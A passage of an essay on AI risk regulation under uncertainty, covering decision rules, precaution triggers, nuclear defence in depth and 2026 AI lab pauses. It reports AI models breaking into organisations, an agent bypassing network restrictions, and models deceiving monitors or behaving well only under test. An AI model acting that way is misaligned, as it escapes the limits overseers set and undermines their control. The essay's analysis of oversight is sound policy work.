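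In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein objects that real precautions usually cost much more than that. Applied to pandemics, maximin could require people to stay at home today, tomorrow and the day after. He also imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand hazards of unknown probability that might be catastrophic, along with many less severe hazards that are quite likely. If it spends everything on eliminating one possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad event with a 90% chance of happening.

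Unlisted hazards make this objection stronger. Gardiner limits his principle to credible threats, but nobody can judge the credibility of a hazard that nobody has described. If the mere possibility of an unlisted catastrophe is enough for maximin to apply, it forbids almost every new technology. It might also forbid withholding a model, because the worst case could be a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop.

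Sunstein still defends maximin where one option has a much worse worst case than the other and choosing the safer one sacrifices little. A regulator might use it to choose between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to a few monitored customers first, if little would be lost by the delay. This is a narrower use than deciding whether to allow the model at all.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls maximin "a blunt tool" and recommends considering the best case too. The rule he finds most practical, α-maxmin, values each option at

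$$\alpha \times \text{worst case} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best case}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for someone who looks only at the worst case. With the range of 5 to 80, approving the model is worth $-4\alpha + 3.5(1-\alpha)$, which is positive if $\alpha$ is below about 0.47. An official who gave the worst case a weight of 0.3 would approve, and one who gave it 0.6 would refuse.

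Farber likes this rule because it needs only simple arithmetic and answers to three questions that politicians and the public can understand: what is the best case worth considering, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should the government be? The third answer is openly a value judgement, and he thinks elected or appointed officials should make it themselves instead of leaving it hidden in experts' calculations.

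For unlisted hazards, however, setting the worst case is as hard as choosing a reserve, because nothing in the assessment shows whether the range should end at 80 or 200. Raising the top of the range from 80 to 200 lowers the worst case from −4 to −16, and the regulator should then approve only if $\alpha$ is below 0.18. The official with a weight of 0.3 would now refuse.

Farber also describes robust decision making, a method from the RAND research institute. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for the conditions in which a policy fails, and revise the policy. A computer can't simulate a hazard that nobody has described, but the regulator can vary the size of unlisted risk and see where its decision fails, which in the example is at 40.

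### Break-even analysis

In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Sunstein recommended break-even analysis to regulators who can't quantify a rule's benefits. They should ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. Rules often lack such estimates. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that 36.7% of the 30 major American rules in one category that the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits.

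In the example, the regulator has to ask whether the model's unlisted risk exceeds 40 in 100,000, which is two-thirds of its listed risk of 60 in 100,000. An official who knows how often searches find new hazards might prefer to judge the absolute figure, while one who knows the history of rockets and reactors might prefer to judge the ratio.

Sometimes a rough range is enough. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt the rule, even if nobody can say which end of the range is more likely, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But Sunstein accepts that the method can't settle cases of pure Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put useful limits on the range.

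If the range for unlisted risk includes values on both sides of 40, the regulator also has to consider the cost of each mistake. Let $B$ be the cost of wrongly refusing the model and $L$ the loss from wrongly accepting it:

| | Unlisted risk is 40 or less | Unlisted risk is above 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | No mistake | Lose $L$ |
| Refuse | Lose $B$ | No mistake |

If $q$ is the chance that unlisted risk exceeds 40, approving has an expected cost of $qL$ and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-q)B$. The regulator should refuse when

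$$qL > (1-q)B, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad q > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing are equally bad, it should refuse when $q$ is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if wrongly accepting is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

$L$ is much smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, because even a model that exceeds the tolerance will probably not cause one in a given year. With the invented values above, a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, but wrongly accepting a model whose unlisted risk is 80 costs $4 billion on average.

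$L$ also has to reflect how far above 40 the risk might be. Suppose there is a 95% chance that unlisted hazards add 10 and a 5% chance that they add 1,000. $B$ is then $3 billion and $L$ is $96 billion, so the threshold is about 3%. The 5% chance exceeds it, so the regulator should refuse. If the regulator asked only whether unlisted risk was more likely than not to exceed 40, it would approve. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, warns regulators against this mistake when there is a small chance of enormous harm beyond the break-even point.

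### Whether the coarser question is easier

When every reasonable estimate leads to the same decision, break-even analysis avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to numerical estimates. Under a limit of 100, a model with a listed risk of 98 has room for only 2 more, so a regulator with good reason to think unlisted hazards add at least 5 can refuse the model without choosing a single estimate for them.

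The model in the example is a harder case. Ord's ratio of a quarter would put unlisted risk at 15, while the NASA ratio of 1 would put unlisted and underestimated risk together at 60. These figures lie on either side of 40, so the regulator has to estimate $q$. Estimating $q$ is a coarser judgement than choosing a reserve, but it is still a probability judgement about hazards nobody has identified.

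Coarser judgements are often more reliable. Farber agrees that someone who can't put a risk at 15% may still be able to say it's between 10% and 20%. But he doubts that agencies which can't make a reliable central estimate will find reliable upper and lower limits. They failed to anticipate that terrorists would use passenger jets as weapons, or that a tsunami could lead to a nuclear meltdown. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may also come to treat a small risk as zero. He worries that the simplicity of break-even analysis could give officials too much confidence in a subjective decision.

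A regulator that uses the test consistently also ends up with a reserve. If it approves a model with a listed risk of 70 and refuses one with a listed risk of 80, using the same threshold and the same view of unlisted hazards, it is acting as if its reserve were between 20 and 30. With a threshold of 10%, the regulator is 90% confident that unlisted risk doesn't exceed the implied reserve. A critic who calls an explicit reserve of 25 arbitrary could say the same of these two decisions.

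The test still has an advantage over announcing a reserve of 25, because it separates a question of fact from a question of value. Assessors can argue about $q$, while officials who answer to the public decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. A developer whose model fails can see which of these to challenge. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Certainty* (Masur and Posner, 2018) would let agencies guess when they lack data, as long as they treat the guess as a starting probability and update it when they learn more. A regulator could do this with $q$, such as by lowering it after an independent search found nothing.

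The judgement becomes harder as the possible loss grows. When $B$ and $L$ are similar, the regulator only has to judge whether unlisted risk is more likely than not to exceed 40. When $L$ is 99 times $B$, it has to judge whether that chance is above 1%. Two assessors who estimate 0.5% and 2% would then reach opposite decisions, and the regulator probably wouldn't have nearly enough evidence to tell which of them was right.

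## Precaution triggers that use no probability

A precaution trigger is a written rule that specifies a worrying, observable condition and the action that must follow. Nobody has to estimate a probability to apply it, so a regulator can decide in advance how to respond even if assessors can't agree whether a danger has a 0.5% or a 2% chance.

### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has four parts. Here is an invented one for a developer that lets a model work on its own inside a closed test environment:

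| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The model contacts an outside computer without permission |
| Action | Staff stop every run of that model within an hour |
| Authority | The head of security orders the stop, and no product manager can overrule it |
| Test for resuming | An outside reviewer can explain how the contact happened, and the repaired system prevents it in 1,000 attempts |

Two people looking at the same logs should agree on whether the trigger condition has occurred. "The model gives serious cause for concern" fails this test, because a manager who wants to carry on can always say the concern isn't serious. For the same reason, the developer has to decide beforehand what action will follow and who has the authority to take it.

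People often forget to set a test for resuming after a pause. Without one, the pause may end when the company loses patience, or it may never end. Explaining the failure matters more than completing 1,000 attempts without it, since such a run only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens less than about 3 times in 1,000. A widely used model could reach 1,000 attempts in minutes.

### Signs of a hazard nobody has listed

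Most published AI triggers are capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and they cover only listed hazards. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of this kind for the main risks it names. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, at least one tier must be beyond what the model can already do, so signatories always have a threshold written down before a model reaches it.

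A trigger for unlisted hazards has to respond to signs that people don't understand the model, such as a failed prediction. Suppose a developer writes down that a new model will solve between 40% and 60% of a set of programming tasks, and the model solves 85%. The tasks may be harmless, but the developer's risk estimates probably rest on the same mistaken beliefs about what the model can do.

Unexplained behaviour is another sign, but it is harder to turn into a rule. CENTRY, the monitoring proposal that scores how surprising each behaviour is, could flag anything it had given a probability below 1 in 1,000. If a model handles a million conversations a day and the predictions are accurate, this could cause about 1,000 false alarms a day. A better trigger would be behaviour that investigators still can't explain after three days.

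A near miss is an event that would have caused serious harm if one more thing had gone wrong. People can easily take it as reassurance, as NASA's engineers partly did when foam struck earlier Shuttle flights without destroying them. A trigger written beforehand makes this harder. It also works before anyone knows whether the cause was a listed hazard or a new one.

### When a mere possibility is enough

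A trigger takes effect only after something happens. Some people would restrict a model earlier, because it might do something terrible that nobody has imagined. Hansson (2005) calls this kind of reasoning a mere possibility argument in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an article about nanotechnology.

A mere possibility argument can be sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to fire it at his head for fun, a companion should stop him, even if she has no reason to think it is loaded. But people can make one against anything, since almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war.

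Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects asks whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible and as important. Someone who says that a new model might cause an indescribable disaster must also consider that it might prevent one. The test of alternative causes asks whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. If a rival's similar model is already in public use, withholding the new one may do little to prevent the harm.

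An argument about unknown effects can survive these tests if something about the particular case makes it worse than the alternatives. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one and aerate the soil better. Scientists show that it won't cause erosion, catch more diseases or do any other harm that anyone has suggested. Hansson thinks refusing to release it would still be reasonable.

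Hansson gives novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems as signs of a serious case. He also looks for an asymmetry, meaning that one option involves much more uncertainty than another. The table applies these criteria to two AI releases:

| Criterion | Small update to a model on the developer's servers | First release of a much more autonomous model that anyone can download |
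|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Weak: keeping the old version is about as uncertain | Strong: a limited release would be far less uncertain |
| Novelty | Low | High |
| Limits in space and time | The developer can withdraw it | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Complex systems | Little change from the old version | People may connect it to markets, power grids or widely used software |

The second release meets all four criteria, and the first barely meets any. Whether a frontier model (one of the most capable available) meets the criteria can therefore depend on how its developer releases it. Hansson treats asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient, and he offers no formula for combining the criteria.

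Evidence can sometimes show that a technology is less novel than it looks. Physicists once worried that a new particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space have always struck the planet with at least as much energy. AI developers have no comparable evidence, only experience with earlier models, which becomes less useful as new models become more capable.

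A precaution triggered by a mere possibility can also block the research that would show whether the danger is real. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned scientists against making polywater, a supposed form of water that might convert all the water on Earth. Experiments soon showed that polywater didn't exist. If scientists had obeyed the warning, they might never have found this out. A regulator that stopped all testing of a worrying AI model could likewise prevent people from learning whether it was dangerous.

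### Why nuclear regulators use numbers and barriers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses numerical limits without relying on them to cover unknown failures. When the owner of a reactor wants to change its design or operation, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) compares the calculated increase in the yearly chance of core damage with these limits:

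| Increase in yearly chance | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | The NRC will consider the change, and normally needs no figure for the total |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

The NRC describes the boundaries as "intentionally blurry" because the underlying calculations are approximate. A change that meets the limits must also leave sufficient safety margins and preserve defence in depth, and the owner must monitor its effects.

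Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that people are still protected if one fails. A reactor's design should withstand shocks, other systems should prevent core damage if it doesn't, a containment building should hold in radioactive material, and emergency plans should protect people nearby. The NRC values this approach because it allows for "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms", which no risk assessment includes. A containment building, for example, can hold in radioactive material even if nobody predicted what damaged the core.

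The NRC does not put a figure on these unknown mechanisms because nobody has analysed their contribution to the risk, so its size is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine. The agency calls this completeness uncertainty and directs reactor owners to separate advice in Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues' *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2017). The NRC's earlier draft of that guidance applies the term both to known factors that have no agreed method of assessment, such as the quality of a plant's management, and to phenomena that nobody has recognised, which are the only ones that correspond to unlisted hazards.

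The NRC still uses a margin. It lets owners deal with gaps in their analysis by meeting stricter limits, which would have the same effect as a reserve, though it sets no standard size for one. It also permits only small increases in risk, partly because new safety problems keep emerging in a mature industry. Its practice therefore supports using barriers together with numbers, but gives little support for replacing numbers with barriers.

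Barriers can be criticized as arbitrary, just as a reserve can. In the NRC's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), an advisory committee complained about "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth". It said officials had used these appeals to resist changes that risk calculations appeared to support, such as new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes.

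AI may need defence in depth even more than reactors do. The NRC uses it partly to compensate for a lack of operating experience with new technologies. An AI developer could apply it by restricting what a model is allowed to do, monitoring it, keeping it off outside networks and preparing to shut it down. The NRC also warns reactor owners against relying too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker physical protection. By the same reasoning, disconnecting a model from the internet is better than telling staff to watch its traffic.

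The barriers have to fail independently. If each of three barriers fails one time in ten, all three fail together only once in 1,000, provided that one failure doesn't make another more likely. At Browns Ferry, a single fire disabled five cooling systems. A model that learns to deceive one automated monitor may deceive every monitor built the same way.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognises the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists don't yet have the data to assess fully. From this principle it concludes only that companies should consider how fast models are improving and spreading when they identify risks, though its detailed duties do more to address unlisted hazards.

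Companies' evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities. Companies must also choose "trigger points" for extra, lighter tests, such as a certain amount of training or a wider group of users. Reaching one of these points starts a test but doesn't stop anything.

Companies must monitor their models after release. The Future of Life Institute's copy lists possible methods, including anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. Companies must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which gives outsiders a real chance of finding something the company missed. Companies generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

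The company must review its safety framework after a serious incident or near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable. If it concludes that the risks are unacceptable, it can't proceed until it has dealt with them, and it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The condition for stopping is therefore the company's own judgement, which is much less definite than the condition in the invented trigger, contact with an outside computer.

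Measure 7.2 comes closest to a trigger for unlisted hazards. It requires a company to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, if the explanation is that staff can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, one condition would be evidence that the reasoning doesn't match what the model does. Such evidence would undermine the case for the model's safety even if no one had described the catastrophe that might follow. The measure requires only the conditions, but a company could add what it would stop if a condition were met and who would order it.

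These triggers also require someone to watch for new hazards. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of this part warned that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office. They asked for a technical foresight unit. Without one, the Office would depend heavily on the companies it supervises to discover new kinds of danger.

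### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

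The change makes the decision to stop depend on Anthropic's competitive position as well as on the model. Anthropic might pause work on a dangerous model when it was well ahead and continue work on an equally dangerous one when it was not. Pausing alone might let less careful companies take the lead, but companies are usually most tempted to ignore a warning when they face competition, so the exception removes the pledge when it would have mattered most.

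Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic apparently took these steps in response to the break-ins.

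After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Another pause that month had a different cause. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. Presumably each piece of work could restart once it met them.

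OpenAI stopped much more in September. On the 20th, an agent in training bypassed a network restriction and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The pause was to last until OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards.

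Only the pause on Astra seems to have followed from a written threshold. OpenAI's safety framework already listed cyber capability as a hazard and defined a critical level for it. Neither company appears to have published a rule beforehand that required any of the other pauses.

These events show that developers can stop expensive work in response to a warning sign without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. They also show how much a company decides for itself when no written trigger applies. OpenAI chose what to stop, and outsiders can't check when a company has become "confident". The September incident came less than a month after OpenAI's largest run resumed, so the conditions for resuming may have been too weak, but it's also possible that no reasonable test would have found the new failure.

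### Keeping a trigger under competition

A company that writes its own trigger can weaken it by interpreting the condition narrowly, keeping the pause short, or rewriting the rule when following it becomes expensive. It can also avoid setting off the trigger by not running tests that might reveal surprises.

A regulator could make this harder by applying the same trigger to every developer and deciding for itself when work may resume. It could require a minimum amount of outside testing and a public record of each time the condition occurred. It could also delay any weakening of a trigger by six months, so that companies couldn't weaken one during an incident. The NRC requires a reactor owner who asks for a change to justify it, and an AI regulator could require the same of a developer that wants to restart.

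OpenAI's November 2026 proposal on capability thresholds would apply to all developers, which would reduce their fear of losing ground to rivals. Because it relies on capability thresholds, it would still need separate triggers for near misses and unexplained behaviour.

### Hazards that give no warning

A trigger can't prevent a catastrophe that comes without warning. A model might also behave well whenever it is tested. *Dark Speculation* warns that a misaligned system could favour harmful actions because people hadn't imagined them.

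Some harms go undetected even after they begin. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines chemicals that each cause five extra cancers among 1,000 exposed people. Doctors will notice if the cancer is a liver tumour that almost nobody gets otherwise. But if it is lung cancer, which 100 of the 1,000 would have developed anyway, the total rises from 100 to 105. Chance alone typically changes the total by about nine or ten, so nobody could detect the extra cases.

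An AI model that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people could do great harm. Each death would look ordinary and no incident report would mention the model, so a trigger based on near misses would never fire. Better monitoring might help, for example by comparing patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't, but someone would first have to suspect that the medical advice was causing harm.

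Hansson points out that such hidden harms can be large, because studies of human populations reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. For a disease that kills one person in ten, an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100 could therefore go undetected, although common proposals for negligible risk are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

### Whether a threshold hides a probability

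Critics can object that every trigger relies on an unstated probability. A developer stops a model that contacts an outside computer, but not one that misspells a word, because the developer thinks the first event is more likely to precede a disaster. Hopster, writing about precaution and climate change, finds general agreement that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm rather than a far-fetched fantasy. Deciding which possibilities are realistic looks very much like judging how probable they are.

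The break-even test shows what a trigger assumes about probability. Suppose a regulator should stop a model once there is more than a 10% chance that unlisted risk exceeds 40 in 100,000. If the regulator initially puts that chance at 2%, a warning sign must be at least 5.4 times as likely when the risk is that high as when it isn't to justify stopping. If the initial estimate is 0.2%, the sign must be about 55 times as likely. A regulator that chooses a trigger without stating these figures is still acting as if some combination of them were true.

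Hansson sees a version of this problem in his own tests, which ask whether one effect is "not less plausible" than another. He acknowledges in a note that translating everything into degrees of plausibility would arguably bring probabilities back "through the backdoor". He answers that the condition is also met when people cannot tell which effect is more plausible.

In his 2004 article, Hansson gives a more practical defence. People can't keep track of a probability for everything, so cruder attitudes such as "it is possible that this may happen" are sometimes more useful. These attitudes also change with the stakes. For example, someone who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, yet refuse to let anybody fire it at his head. Hansson adds that governments may reasonably act on evidence of danger that falls short of scientific proof, as long as scientists assess that evidence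 carefully.

This explains why a trigger can be useful without a stated probability, but it doesn't refute the critics. Their objection is strongest against the claim that triggers avoid judgement altogether. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves impossibility results for two versions of that principle, which show how hard it is to combine the principle with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A trigger that requires a four-week pause involves such a trade-off, and whoever chose four weeks over four months should be able to defend that choice.

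The judgement behind a trigger is still easier to test than the one behind a reserve. If a trigger fires 12 times in a year and investigators find a harmless cause 11 times, the regulator learns how often it gives false alarms and can improve the condition that sets it off. A reserve produces no comparable record. Under either method, a missed danger can go unnoticed until it does visible harm.

### A trigger, a reserve and both together

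The invented model described earlier has a listed risk of 60, against a tolerance of 100. If one unlisted hazard adds 50, the true total is 110 and the model is too dangerous. The table compares a hazard that gives early signs with one that gives none. It assumes that when a hazard gives signs, the trigger lets people prevent four out of five of the catastrophes it would otherwise cause, which reduces the added risk from 50 to 10.

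| Rule | Hazard with early signs | Hazard without early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | Approve, total 70 | Approve, total 110 |
| Reserve of 20 alone | Approve, total 110 | Approve, total 110 |
| Reserve of 50 alone | Refuse | Refuse |
| Trigger and reserve of 20 | Approve, total 70 | Approve, total 110 |
| Trigger and reserve of 50 | Refuse | Refuse |

When there are early signs, the trigger alone gives the best result, because people can use the model and the total stays within the tolerance. A reserve of 50 would rule out a model that the trigger could have made acceptable. Without early signs, the trigger has no effect, and only a reserve above 40 prevents the mistake.

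A refused model can still pass with a reserve of 50 if the developer adds the virus filter from the earlier example, which cuts listed risk to 45. Total risk is then 95 if the unlisted hazard gives no signs, and 55 if it gives signs and the regulator also has a trigger. The reserve helps by forcing the developer to leave room for the unlisted hazard.

A regulator with a good trigger could also hold a smaller reserve, covering only what the trigger would miss. If the regulator thinks the two kinds of hazard are equally likely, the remaining unlisted risk averages 30. With a reserve of 30, the original model passes. But that figure depends on guesses about the size of the hazard, the chance of early signs and how well people would respond to them, so the reserve is smaller but no easier to estimate.

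The trigger can help correct the reserve later. If a near miss has an unlisted cause, the regulator could treat it like a successful search, raising the reserve by 10, and require the model to meet the new limit before work resumes.
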